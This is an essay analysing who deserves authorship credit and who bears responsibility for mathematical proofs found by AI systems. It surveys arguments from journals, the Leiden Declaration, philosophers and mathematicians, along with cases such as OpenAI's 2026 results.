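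The obvious objection is that the professor has robbed a student, whereas a machine has no career to damage. Lazić expects this and points out that the people who say it also talk of their "conversations with AI" and debate whether it is sentient. That accuses them of inconsistency but doesn't answer the objection. A better reply is that the professor also let readers and hiring committees think he had solved the problem himself, and that harm is the same whether or not the real solver has feelings. His note would correct some readers, but others would see only the citation, as happened within a week with the spanning-tree paper.

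Still, the example proves less than Lazić wants. The professor chose the problem and, if the note is honest, checked the solution. Many laboratory scientists would see nothing wrong with listing him as an author after the student. Mathematicians are stricter, and a supervisor who suggested the question will often stay off the paper. Everyone can agree only that the professor is not the *sole* author.

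Lazić also objects to how people read the German Research Foundation's code of conduct, whose explanations of authorship mention helping to draft the manuscript as something that could justify it. He thinks people who sign AI papers now treat drafting as sufficient by itself, so that polishing a machine's text makes them authors. This reading would fail under ICMJE's rules, because drafting is only one of the four conditions an author must meet.

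### The student who relayed a chatbot

Fortnow's imaginary student, who pasted his professor's emails into ChatGPT and sent back the replies, has a weaker claim to authorship than Lazić's professor. The student supplied no question, no idea and no check, and almost nobody would keep him on the byline.

That verdict is harder to reconcile with what Fortnow says elsewhere in the same post on Computational Complexity. He would list as an author a researcher who gave a released model a single prompt, even though that researcher typed about as much as the student. He then imagines an AI mathematician that needs no prompts, reads papers and occasionally writes its own, and he thinks whoever built it is their author. He leaves open the case of someone who merely tells an ordinary agent to be a research mathematician.

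Fortnow seems to pick the nearest human as the author in each case. The student is left off the author list because Fortnow is there to sign, and the lone researcher stays on it because nobody else is. This is a workable way to name an author when one is required, but it doesn't establish who earned the credit.

The student could instead have read every reply, thrown out the wrong ones and forwarded only what he was prepared to defend. Fortnow would then have had a slower but much more reliable correspondent. In that case it is no longer obvious whether the student should come off the paper, and the original example doesn't settle the question.

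### Buying a correct paper

Paper mills are groups that produce fake research papers and sell them to scientists. By one estimate, their papers make up at least 2% of submissions across the sciences. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, explains how a mill could sell correct papers instead. The mill would train a program to recognise important mathematical questions and generate them in bulk. AI systems would try all of them and solve a small percentage. Formal verification, in which a program checks each step of a proof, would remove the failed attempts, and the mill would sell the rest to mathematicians who wanted publications.

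The mill's papers would all be true, and the only fraud would be in who got credit for them. That credit would affect hiring, promotion and grants. Dolores-Cuenca, a postdoc at Yonsei University in South Korea, described the idea to researchers at two meetings, hoping they would tell him it was impossible. Some thought it plausible within a few years and could not suggest how a journal would notice. The review process doesn't establish whether the person who submitted a paper bought it, or even knows what it says. Software that detects AI-written text doesn't help, because the buyer can rewrite the paper. A poor talk proves little, since the speaker may be nervous or new to the topic. Dolores-Cuenca is warning of a possibility and reports no such mill in operation.

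Giovanni Mongardi drew a more radical conclusion in a comment that theHigherGeometer reposted. Everybody condemns buying a finished paper, even if the buyer then rewrites it and learns its content. Some people accept putting a known question to a language model, understanding the answer and writing it down. Mongardi thinks it would be impossible to tell the two apart, and that nobody can therefore claim authorship of any theorem in a world where AI proves theorems.

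There can be honest authors even if readers can't identify them. A bought essay may look like an honest one, but only the student with the honest one wrote it. If readers can't tell the cases apart, they have reason to trust every byline less, which hurts honest authors.

The comparison is more useful as an argument about checking. Mongardi's buyer may have studied the paper until he can defend every line. He would then have done everything a checker does, but most people still wouldn't call him its author. ACM lists purchased authorship as a violation alongside gift authorship, with no exception for buyers who have studied what they bought. So understanding a proof thoroughly is not enough to make someone its author. This is the best argument I have found that checking doesn't earn authorship, because understanding the paper is the only thing the buyer has in common with an author.

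One might reply that people condemn the buyer for lying. So let him be honest, and print a note saying that he bought the proof from a company, read all of it and vouches for it. Most of the offence disappears. But he now sounds like a verifier, and the note gives nobody a new reason to call him the author. A prompter who pasted in a known conjecture and checked the answer would write much the same note, with a subscription in place of the purchase. To do better than the buyer, a prompter has to have done something the buyer didn't, such as picking the question, steering the search, throwing out a bad answer or mending a gap. (Buyers from Dolores-Cuenca's mill wouldn't even have picked the question, since a program does that.)

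### The senior author

The bioethicists Hurshman and colleagues defend people who direct a machine by comparing two professors. Smith runs a large grant and asks her postdoc, Charlie, to write a paper. She gives him the basic idea for the thesis, a rough structure for the argument and some representative citations. She criticises his draft, he revises it, and she checks the argument and references again before adding her name as senior author. Jones does the same with a language model also called Charlie. She lists herself as the only author and describes her own role and the machine's in the paper.

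"Author or verifier" argues that Smith is an author, that Jones contributed exactly what Smith did, and that Jones is therefore an author too. Smith's claim rests on ICMJE's four criteria. The thesis and structure count as conception, her criticism counts as review for intellectual content, and she approves the paper and answers for it. She wrote none of the text, but ICMJE doesn't require that.

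I think this shows that using a machine doesn't reduce what a person has put into a paper. Lazić writes that asking a machine to do the work never earns authorship. That can't be right as a general rule if the same instructions, given to a postdoc, would have earned it. Anyone who denies Jones authorship must also deny it to Smith and to many heads of laboratories. Hurshman and colleagues accept that this position is consistent, and say only that journals must either recognise Jones as an author or rewrite their criteria.

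They consider several objections. One is that Smith trains a young researcher and Jones doesn't. They agree that this is a loss, and perhaps a reason for universities to discourage what Jones does, but not a difference in what the two women contributed to their papers. Another is that language models invent facts and references, so Jones must check more than Smith does. They conclude, surprisingly, that if she does it properly, her contribution may be in some sense "more authorial". This is an argument that checking counts towards authorship. But Jones also supplied the thesis and structure, and they never say that checking alone would be enough.

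A third objection is that writing expresses someone's intention, and a language model has none, so its text has no author. They answer that Jones makes the text her own by endorsing it as what she wants to say. This answer works reasonably well for a bioethics essay but badly for a theorem, since any convinced reader endorses the proof.

The analogy does not extend to the typical checker in mathematics. Jones had a thesis, whereas a mathematician who gives a system a well-known conjecture supplies only a question that everyone in the field already had, and the system returns the structure of the proof along with the answer. Without the thesis, the structure and the citations, Jones would have contributed only critical reading, approval and accountability. Hurshman and colleagues themselves make their conclusion depend on the human having supplied ideas and supervision.

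Smith and Jones contributed the same amount, but Smith is listed after her postdoc, in the senior author's place, while Jones is the only name on her paper. Hurshman and colleagues notice that this is unfair to Smith and see in it a pragmatic reason to list the model as an author, though they don't commit to a policy. Jones's byline also looks like the one Lazić's professor gave himself, and only her statement about the AI's role separates her from him. The analogy justifies giving Jones a share of the credit, but an alphabetical byline in mathematics can't show a share.

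### Choosing the question, judging the answer, repairing the proof

Most real papers fall somewhere between Jones and the mill's customer. The two preprints on unclonable encryption are a good test because two groups used the same model on the same question. Unclonable encryption uses quantum physics to stop anyone from making two readable copies of a secret message. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes what each group did.

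Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier. When he heard it was still open, he set the model to work in two-hour stretches, checking its progress after each one and redirecting it where necessary. After several rounds he had a proof he believed and a rough draft, which he cleaned up and reorganised. Ananth and Sahai instead used a system built at the University of California, Los Angeles, that helps models propose and criticise solutions. Their paper reached the preprint server 3 hours and 18 minutes before his.

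A quite different method reached the same result in the same week, which would be unlikely if Ragavan's steering had been decisive. This suggests that the model mattered more than how people directed it. But this is only one pair of attempts, and all three researchers were specialists who could recognize a promising question. A novice with the same subscription might not have known what to ask or when to stop.

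Choosing the question may soon stop counting as a contribution too. Ananth says that when someone mentions an open problem now, people first check whether GPT can solve it. Once a field works that way, picking a well-known problem doesn't set anyone apart. Finding a question that nobody had thought to ask would still count.

Judging the answer involved more than checking whether it was correct. Just before posting, Ananth remembered that he had seen the model's scheme before. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier in the year. The new result was a proof that it gave the stronger security researchers had been looking for. A line-by-line check would have passed the proof without revealing the earlier work. Ananth's memory changed which part of the paper counted as new, and I think that was an intellectual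 contribution, if a small one.

Repair is the easiest kind of work to defend as grounds for authorship. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) concerns spanning tree congestion, the problem of connecting a network by a tree so that the busiest link doesn't carry too much of the traffic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an initial algorithm and a result on how hard the problem is to approximate. The human authors simplified the algorithm's central decomposition, replaced one of its subroutines, and connected the hardness result to earlier work. They wrote the manuscript themselves and used another model only to proofread it. If a student had brought them the initial algorithm, these contributions would have made them co-authors by any ordinary standard.

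Other papers don't make clear what the AI contributed. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), on using many computers at once to find a spanning tree of nearly minimum total length, says its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra". That could equally describe researchers who tried out their own ideas on a chatbot or researchers who asked for a proof and got one. Lazić ridicules this sort of phrase, and whatever one thinks of his tone, a reader can't judge a contribution that the paper doesn't describe.

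Checking a proof does not seem to be an intellectual contribution if the checker finds nothing wrong and changes nothing. But many people who call their work "verification" did contribute intellectually, because while checking the result they fixed it, simplified it or placed it correctly in the literature.

### The company and the people whose work trained the model

If the ideas came from the machine, the company that built it might claim a share of the credit. One difficulty with Fortnow's view that a released model is only a tool is that ordinary tools don't supply the main idea. But the company's staff didn't supply it either. When 6.2 Astra solved the spanning-tree problem, nobody at OpenAI was working on that paper, and building a system that can prove theorems in general is very different from proving this one.

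OpenAI has since given up the claim even for an unreleased model. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents results that an internal version of Astra found with about $2,000 of computation at the company's own prices. In May, Bubeck had called the unit distance result an achievement of the whole company. By August, OpenAI's position was that claiming human authorship for a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" would misrepresent how it came about. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and they take responsibility for correctness but don't claim the arguments as their own.

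Those employees did roughly what Khanna, Putterman and Song did, but drew the opposite conclusion about the byline. OpenAI does gain from crediting theorems to Astra, since that advertises Astra. On Silicon Reckoner, Harris quotes one of the Leiden Declaration's authors, who finds it "very clever" of the company to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. He also points out that OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish any of the ten papers in an ACM journal. It is fair to point out the company's motive, but its description of the work may still be accurate.

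If a machine can't hold its share of authorship, that share doesn't pass to whoever happens to be present. Harris imagines a pile of blocks that falls over and happens to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The pile isn't an author, he says, because it had no intention of being one. Suppose a passer-by reads the blocks and confirms that the proof is right. Mathematicians ought to be grateful to her for an astonishing find, but she hasn't proved the Riemann hypothesis, and quite possibly nobody has.

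Gowers is even less inclined than Fortnow to give authorship to the mathematicians whose papers went into the training data. He points out that mathematicians are usually delighted when other people learn from their articles, and asks which right a machine infringes by doing the same. He still wants people to try to credit ideas that an AI may have used. Juhász (2026), in *AI and Mathematics*, compares a model with a person who forgets a conversation and later rediscovers its main idea "independently", which human mathematicians already do to each other.

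Supplying a step in the proof gives a researcher a strong claim to credit, unlike having papers in the training data, which is true of almost everyone in the field. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports two such cases among the ten results. The proof on packing spheres in high dimensions depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented as its own. Miller says the company has effectively plagiarised him. The key step in another proof combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute those ideas in the paper, and blames the publicity, which claimed there had been no progress for a decade. OpenAI said it was meeting the standards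 expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

Miller's complaint is about citation, and an ordinary correction can resolve it, but it isn't trivial. The essay *The Leiden Declaration*, a commentary on the document of that name, points out that years of work on a theorem bring no direct reward beyond a line on a CV, and that the rest of the reward depends on being cited. A machine may omit those citations, so somebody who knows the literature has to add them, as Ananth did for Broadbent.

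### Two ways to divide the credit

Gowers imagines that Person A gets a language model to solve an important open problem in one go, and a formal version of the proof leaves no doubt that it is correct. Person B works through the solution and explains it so that other mathematicians can learn from it. Gowers thinks that the "lion's share" of the credit should go to Person B, but that it would differ from the admiration mathematicians now earn for talent and insight. It would be closer to the gratitude people feel towards the writer of a beautiful textbook.

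Neither person in the example is a checker, because a computer did the checking. The example therefore supports crediting people for explaining a result, but only for the explanation, and doesn't support putting verifiers on the byline. Person B would be the author of an account of the theorem, much as nine mathematicians signed a digested version of the unit distance proof without claiming to have discovered it.

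How much credit Person B deserves depends on how hard the machine's proof is to follow, and some proofs are very hard. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, could not read the paper without AI help. She asked Astra to state one part of the argument properly, and it did so by combining claims scattered across the text. The episode helps Person B's case because it shows how hard such a proof can be to understand, but hurts it a little because the AI did some of the explaining. Gowers admits to worrying about this too, and sees no strong reason why a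 later model couldn't write the ideal textbook itself.

Qi Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a harsher test. Guo, who teaches at Renmin University of China, would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a human did that part by hand. He counts what remains as the human contribution, and expects it to consist of choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or reformulation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking mathematical responsibility. He compares AI to a high-speed train, which carries a researcher much further with less effort but doesn't choose the destination or bring anyone to the station.

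Subtraction doesn't depend on authors admitting that they used AI. Guo doubts that anyone can reliably detect hidden AI use from the style of the prose, so he would apply the same baseline to every paper. But the baseline rises as models improve, so a mathematician who spends two years finding a proof by hand could lose most of the credit because a newly released model can find it too. Subtraction may be a sensible way to judge how much a paper was needed, but a byline records what people did, and subtraction seems a poor way to judge that.

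His rule also excludes more than prompting from what counts toward authorship. Guo lists checking medium-length deductions, translating arguments for proof assistants, filling in omitted steps and tidying notation among the things AI tools do well. A checker who did only these things would have only the responsibility left as a claim to authorship. Person B would also lose much of the credit, at least where a model could write that kind of explanation on request.

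The unclonable encryption papers come close to a test of his rule, since one group reproduced the other's result with the same model. Very little of either core proof would remain after subtracting what the model can produce. *Flows in High Degree Places* probably retains more human contribution, although nobody has tested whether Claude would have found the simplifications if its authors had asked.

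In the spanning-tree paper, Khanna, Putterman and Song did the work of both Person A and Person B. Gowers would give them little credit for the prompting, but most of the available credit, of the kind a textbook writer gets, for simplifying and clarifying the proof. They would also have a further claim that his example leaves out, because they verified the argument themselves. Under Guo's rule they would get no credit for the main ideas or for choosing so famous a problem. They would keep credit for the responsibility they took on and for whatever part of the simplification Astra would not have managed by itself, but their statement on AI doesn't say how large that part was.

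## Responsibility: who can answer for a machine-made result?

Under Guo's rule, someone who has only checked a machine's proof keeps little besides the responsibility for it. Journals also give responsibility as their reason for not listing AI systems as authors. Many rely on the argument in a February 2023 position statement from COPE (2023), which says that an AI tool cannot be an author because authors must take responsibility for a paper and an AI tool cannot.

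COPE added that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. It holds human authors fully responsible for the manuscript, including any part a tool produced, and liable for breaches of publication ethics. The American Mathematical Society (AMS) adopted COPE's wording in its own *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

### The legal argument and the moral one

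Journals ask authors to sign a licence and to declare any interest that might bias their work. Software cannot legally do either, but it isn't obvious that the author has to be the one who signs. ACM allows a paper to list someone who died before publication if the estate or next of kin agrees, according to the rules that Harris reproduces on Silicon Reckoner. A dead author can't sign a licence, so somebody else does it. A company could do the same for its model. (ACM requires that the dead author met all its other criteria, so this is no argument that software qualifies. It only suggests that the missing signature is a minor obstacle.)

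The legal argument also doesn't rule out listing OpenAI as an author, because a company is a legal entity that can license its copyright and declare its interests. Legislators could give AI systems legal standing, but that would not make the systems any better able to answer for a theorem.

The moral argument is harder to rebut. A group of bioethics editors concede in their *Editors’ Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies* that generative AI may have part of what accountability involves, since a system can produce an explanation of how an article was produced. But they hold that it lacks moral responsibility, which only persons can have.

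That concession has become more important as models have improved. When Moshkovitz could not follow the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, she asked Astra and got a usable reply. A reader puzzled by a machine-generated proof may well learn more from the model than from the person who signed the paper. But answering for a paper means accepting the consequences if it is wrong, as well as replying to questions about it, and a model has no job, grant or reputation to lose. A commenter on Silicon Reckoner argued that accountability means something only if it can make a difference to whoever is held to account, and that at present it makes none to software.

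COPE's argument doesn't imply that whoever takes responsibility for a machine's paper must be its author. COPE treats responsibility as a condition that every author has to meet, and a person can meet one condition of authorship without meeting the rest. A university's lawyer, for example, could accept liability for a clinical trial without becoming an author of the report.

### Co-authors who cannot answer for their own papers

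In *AI Authorship*, a January 2024 post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford, argues that it is arbitrary for COPE to require of machines a kind of responsibility that journals don't require of people. He takes responsibility to mean being in a position to assert a paper's conclusions and to stand behind them as the product of reliable methods. Many human authors are not in that position. A specialist in data analysis may barely understand the hypothesis, and the lead author may lack the expertise to judge the specialist's analysis. Levy still thinks that papers should have some human authors for the time being.

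A few months later, Levy (2024) made the case at greater length in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Much medical research now involves so many specialists that nobody can confirm that every part was done properly. Some sciences depend on models whose development nobody can now retrace, so nobody can answer for the models' results either.

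On a milder reading, ICMJE's accountability criterion requires an author only to make sure that someone investigates any question about the paper. Levy thought this too easy to satisfy, since a research coordinator with no part in the science could do it. Two other ethicists, Gert Helgesson and William Bülow, replied that the milder reading is the sensible one. In their view, authors answer for the part they are competent to judge, and they must raise any problem they suspect elsewhere and help to get it investigated.

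Levy saw three ways to make the rules consistent:

- Journals could drop accountability as a condition. They might then have to accept that AI systems can be authors, and already should be.
- Journals could enforce ICMJE's criteria strictly. Many researchers would fall to a lesser status, which Levy calls "authorship-lite", and some important papers would have no author at all.
- Journals could ask authors to answer only for their own contribution. Levy considers this the smallest change to current practice, and it would still exclude AI, because a system cannot take responsibility even for its own part.

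His objection therefore defeats COPE's wording but doesn't necessarily justify listing machines as authors. One reader of the blog post worried that if journals listed a machine on the grounds that co-authors don't really answer for papers anyway, co-authors could take that as permission to check less.

Levy describes papers with many authors who each understand a part. By contrast, a mathematician who has checked a machine-generated proof on her own understands the whole argument but produced none of it. If people answer only for their own contributions, she answers only for the checking, which leaves nobody to answer for the proof.

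Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, removes this gap by adopting the idea of local responsibility but attaching it to claims instead of tasks. Someone who hands part of the research to a model must be able to understand, justify and defend the claims that depend on its output. Mirończuk calls this capacity "authorial warrant", and without it the person's responsibility is only nominal. A practical test is whether the person can reconstruct the reasoning without treating the model's output as sufficient justification.

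This standard suits a verifier because Mirończuk does not require her to have been able to produce the result herself. A mathematician who would never have found a proof can have full warrant for it after three weeks of reading. Liam Price prompted an AI to solve an Erdős problem but could not vouch for the solution. He could have signed any journal's declaration of accountability and would still have lacked warrant.

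Mirończuk also holds that a model cannot have warrant, because it cannot understand, justify or defend a claim. This is easier to challenge than the bioethics editors' position, now that models produce adequate defences of their own proofs. Mirończuk's stronger reason is that a model is not the kind of agent that can bear responsibility.

### Naming the machine anyway

One can accept all this and still want the machine on the byline, because a byline also tells readers where a result came from. Another commenter on Silicon Reckoner pointed out that ACM already requires every author to answer for everything in a paper. Under that rule, a human author would be responsible for the machine's part even if the machine were listed as a co-author, and the machine would share only the credit.

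*AICID* (2026) proposes giving AI authors their own identifiers, each linked to the human operator who deployed the system. At present a paper by an AI author looks the same in a database as any other, so journals cannot enforce their policies systematically and readers cannot reliably trace who deployed the system. As an example of the harm, the paper cites a 2025 case in which an AI-generated article appeared under a real researcher's name without their knowledge.

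Naming the machine in the byline would help it get credit when others cite the paper. If the byline of the spanning-tree paper had included 6.2 Astra, Zadeh would probably have put it in his table of the problem's history. But an identifier for the machine leads to whoever started the system, and that person may not have read the paper. Readers with a question about the proof would need to find the verifier.

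Robert Pennock, a philosopher at Michigan State University, argues against listing AI as an author in American Scientist (2024). He distinguishes two senses of "responsible". Brake failure may be responsible for a car crash because it caused it, but only a person, such as the mechanic, can be to blame. Similarly, an AI system can cause an error in a paper, and researchers should then fix the system. He thinks they should cite it as they cite a specialised instrument, much as a film's credits mention Panavision cameras.

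He argues that scientific authorship has less to do with writing a paper than with *authorising* it as a fair report of the evidence. He compares signing a paper to endorsing a cheque. By signing, scientists affirm that they have checked the protocols, data, calculations and results, and will stand by them.

Khanna, Putterman and Song did most of what Pennock's account of authorship describes, and few other theories support a verifier's claim to authorship as strongly. But the comparison with a cheque also gives a reason to distinguish the verifier from the author, since the person who endorses a cheque is usually not the person who wrote it, and banks keep track of both. Pennock also describes scientists as discoverers, and holds that unearned credit is unjust. In 2024 he could assume that the people who authorised a result had also discovered it, and his account gives no reason to prefer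 one role over the other when different parties fill them. His preferred solution, which he first proposed in 1996, is to stop calling everyone an author and list what each person did. He left open the possibility that a future AI might be able to bear responsibility, and would then deserve credit as a co-author.

Harris rejects AI authorship on different grounds. He thinks an author must intend to be one, and he doubts that the autonomous AI mathematicians other people imagine would have that intention. On Silicon Reckoner, he asks why such a system would intend to be a mathematician instead of a TikTok influencer or a ballet dancer. On responsibility, he points to the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal. Nobody proposed finding the tank at fault during the decades courts spent deciding who should pay for the deaths and injuries.

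The Bhopal example is persuasive about blame. The condition about intention is weaker, because whether an agent has intentions is as hard to settle as whether it can be responsible. An agent instructed to find open problems, solve them and publish the solutions acts in many ways as if it intended to be an author, and people who deny that it has intentions will mostly be those who already denied that it could be responsible.

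Harris calls this condition a personal analysis and beside the point, and he does not rest his case on it. He draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that the author is a fairly recent social invention. On that view, admitting only human authors is a political decision, and so is admitting machines. Foucault also remarked that in mathematics an author's name is barely more than a label for a theorem. Mathematicians are arguing about these labels because universities also use them to hire and promote people. Otherwise, a theorem could carry a model's name without harming anyone.

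### The Leiden Declaration

On June 2, 2026, a 16-person working group that included Harris released the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It came out of a September 2025 conference at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists discussed the mechanisation of mathematical research. The group set out the values it wants to preserve, the threats it sees to them, and recommendations for individuals, institutions, governments and companies.

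One of the values is that mathematical results have specific authors, who take credit for the discovery and responsibility for its correctness. Several of the recommendations to individual mathematicians depend on it:

- When mathematicians use automated tools, responsibility for correct arguments, and for complete and accurate citations, stays "exclusively with the human authors".
- "Credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community", and automated systems should receive neither. AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it.
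- Because automated tools are bad at attribution, mathematicians must make an active effort to find and credit the sources that made a result possible. If they cannot do so satisfactorily, they should state this in the paper.

The value concerns specific people, while the recommendation on authorship concerns humans in general. This difference doesn't matter for an ordinary theorem, but it does for the unit distance disproof. That proof certainly depends on collective human labour, through the mathematics the model drew on, but no particular person discovered it. The working group did not address whether someone who checks a machine's proof becomes its author. The rule about correctness assigns responsibility to "the human authors", which presupposes that a paper has some.

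The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the worldwide federation of mathematical societies, endorsed the Declaration, first through its Committee on Publishing and then as a whole. The Royal Dutch Mathematical Society also endorsed it. Two groups that work on formal proof gave measured endorsements. The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University described the Declaration as a first step with intentionally modest recommendations, and the Mathlib Initiative called it a starting point for discussion. Harris reports that Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, gave it his wholehearted support in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. At the end of July, Harris noticed that no signatory had listed Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation. By late November, the Declaration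 had 4,445 signatures.

Signing the Declaration creates no enforceable obligation. *When mathematicians push back*, written by lawyers at McDermott, describes it as a voluntary code that relies on reputation, but notes that many enforceable standards begin that way.

Gowers took part in the Leiden conference, is glad that the Declaration exists, and agrees with almost all of its advice to individual mathematicians. He did not sign because it states confidently several things he is uncertain about. Among its recommendations to individuals, the passage on the humanity of authorship troubled him most. Gowers imagines an AI system that reads the literature by itself, solves many of the problems it finds there, and has a program formalise the solutions, so that nobody can seriously doubt them. A human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. He doesn't think mathematicians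 should have to call such results undesirable. If theorems stopped carrying people's names, he suggests, that might be no worse than stars not being named after astronomers.

He is more afraid that people will stop putting in the years it takes to understand mathematics, leaving a vast literature that nobody can use. To prevent that, he would give up some current values, including the ownership of results. Hales told Harris that he was not endorsing the Declaration on the same grounds, and both men cited the unit distance disproof.

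Harris takes them to be saying that an AI is the legitimate author of that proof. That goes further than Gowers, at least, went in his post, where he writes that no human should get the credit and imagines a future in which theorems belong to nobody. The two cases raise different problems, but in both, a reader who finds an error doesn't know whom to write to.

Gowers's example also rests on the assumption that a formally checked proof leaves nothing to answer for. The program confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to check that the statement matches the result given in the paper's title. Gowers, who knows no Lean, recently had Aristotle, an AI system, formalise a complicated paper in it. This is very convenient, but a person in his position depends on someone else to read the formal statement.

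A correct proof can also come with false claims about who did what before. Gowers expects AI systems to get better at revealing their sources, and expects attribution to matter less as ownership fades. He may be right in the long run, but for now citations help mathematicians get and keep jobs.

In his essay *The Leiden Declaration*, the mathematician David Bachman says he thinks the Declaration protects the culture of mathematics more than its values. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly but not the older results behind those. As machine-generated theorems multiply, human work will move further back in the chain of citations, however careful everyone is, and the Declaration's recommendations do nothing to prevent this.

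Bachman also asked what mathematicians should do with proofs that nobody can read, and imagined a 10-billion-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A real proof too long to read arrived five months later, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take one person about 24 years of full-time work. Nobody can vouch for each line as a careful co-author would, so whoever vouches for the proof has to vouch for its statement and for the program that checks it.

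### OpenAI's ten results

OpenAI came close to Gowers's example on August 1, 2026, when it released its ten advances. Astra had found the arguments and written a Lean certificate for each. The problems included how densely spheres can fill a space and how hard it is to find the closest point in a lattice, which matters for cryptography. OpenAI took responsibility for correctness but declined to claim human authorship, and in the same paragraph expressed deep respect for the Declaration's signers.

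Harris thought the two statements plainly contradicted each other. He ran the paragraph through Pangram, a program that estimates whether text is machine-written. It classed the sentence that rejects human authorship as AI-generated and the rest as human. He has no opinion on how reliable the program is. Even if Pangram was right, OpenAI is as responsible for that sentence as for the others, because a company has to answer for anything it publishes under its name.

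OpenAI's offer covered the correctness of the results, which a computer had already checked. After specialists had gone through the nearly 250 pages, Miller and Fournier-Facio objected to what OpenAI had said, or failed to say, about earlier work. Nobody who complained to Scientific American said that a theorem was false.

Fournier-Facio was at first stunned by the result on non-sofic groups, which shows that some groups cannot be approximated in a particular way by simpler ones. It looked less novel to him once he examined it as he would a human's work. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote one of the papers whose ideas the result combined, was more generous, calling it "creative and at the same time elementary".

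Miller, whose argument the sphere-packing proof used without credit, accused OpenAI of disregarding earlier work deliberately and systematically, which he said pointed to research misconduct. The evidence he gave supports a lesser charge, because a missing citation in one proof could also mean that staff did not know the literature on sphere packing and did not ask anyone who did. That is still a serious failure, since under the Declaration's wording the people responsible for a paper answer for its citations too. A model trained on much of the published literature can reproduce an argument without any sign of where it came from, so whoever takes responsibility for the paper has to search for the source.

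OpenAI promised small updates to the paper and corrected its announcement, which had claimed a decade without progress. In that respect, the company behaved much as an ordinary author should after leaving out a reference.

A university can investigate a professor for plagiarism, and the professor's reputation suffers in the meantime. OpenAI, however, had released the results itself, so no journal editor could demand a correction, and the statement named no employee whom Miller could hold to account. Fournier-Facio wants the company held to the same academic standards as everyone else, since it now takes full part in research. If he is right that the publicity let OpenAI's mathematicians down, the people who understood the result did not control what the company said about it.

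A month later, the Navier–Stokes result raised a harder problem. Before OpenAI's model produced that result, Buckmaster and Alpöge had done their own unpublished work on the Euler equations, and Buckmaster had been using OpenAI's Codex. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) framed the issue as whether researchers can safely use the leading companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, OpenAI denied that any employee or agent had seen the pair's work before it became public, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

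A human author can usually say whether he has read a rival's draft. Here the company that built the model, with all the records it chose to keep, could not say for certain whether the draft had contributed anything. An outside verifier would know far less. She can confirm that a proof is correct and search the published literature for its ideas, but she cannot find out what unpublished work went into the model. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's proof borrowed from the pair. But nobody can take full responsibility for the originality of a machine-generated result, and the most an honest signer can do is follow the Declaration's advice and say so in the paper.

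### Responsibility without credit

OpenAI deliberately separated credit from responsibility. The commenter who doubted that software can be accountable thinks that whoever takes credit for the good parts of a publication should also take the blame for the bad ones. By that principle, AI companies that want credit for what their systems produce should also accept liability for any damage it causes. The commenter wondered whether they would.

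Science already breaks this principle, mostly by crediting people for papers they could not defend as a whole. Levy's specialists are one example, and the thousands of people on the largest medical bylines are another. A verifier who is not an author would have the opposite problem, because she would answer for the whole paper and get no credit for it.

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) attributes to Porsdam Mann and colleagues the argument that people who rely on AI expose themselves to blame if things go wrong without deserving corresponding praise if things go well. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) calls this "losing on both sides" and gives it as a practical reason to assign authorship to a human who can defend the work and, if necessary, retract it.

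This remedy would end the mismatch between a verifier's blame and her credit, but only by crediting her with a discovery she didn't make. The mismatch is also less unfair than it sounds. An auditor who signs off a company's accounts can face penalties for missing a fraud but gets no praise for the company's profits. Auditors accept this because they are paid, and because a firm can build a reputation on careful audits. OpenAI's staff are in a similar position, since they have salaries and an employer that benefits when Astra gets the credit. A mathematician at a university who spends three weeks checking a machine's proof gets neither benefit for that work, and if the paper doesn't count towards her career, she has little reason to do it.

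Schuklenk, a philosopher who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, would separate responsibility from credit completely. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026) reports that some people now send the journal two or three full-length manuscripts a week on a wide range of subjects, and that editors cannot reliably tell who or what wrote them. He thinks editors should stop trying and instead require a guarantor for every submission. This named person would vouch that the paper is accurate and its sources exist, and would face professional sanctions if either claim is false. Anyone who has reviewed, fact-checked and approved an AI-drafted manuscript could sign, and hiring committees and funders could work out who deserves credit. Drummond Rennie of the medical journal *JAMA* and his colleagues had argued for guarantors before AI-written papers became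 a concern.

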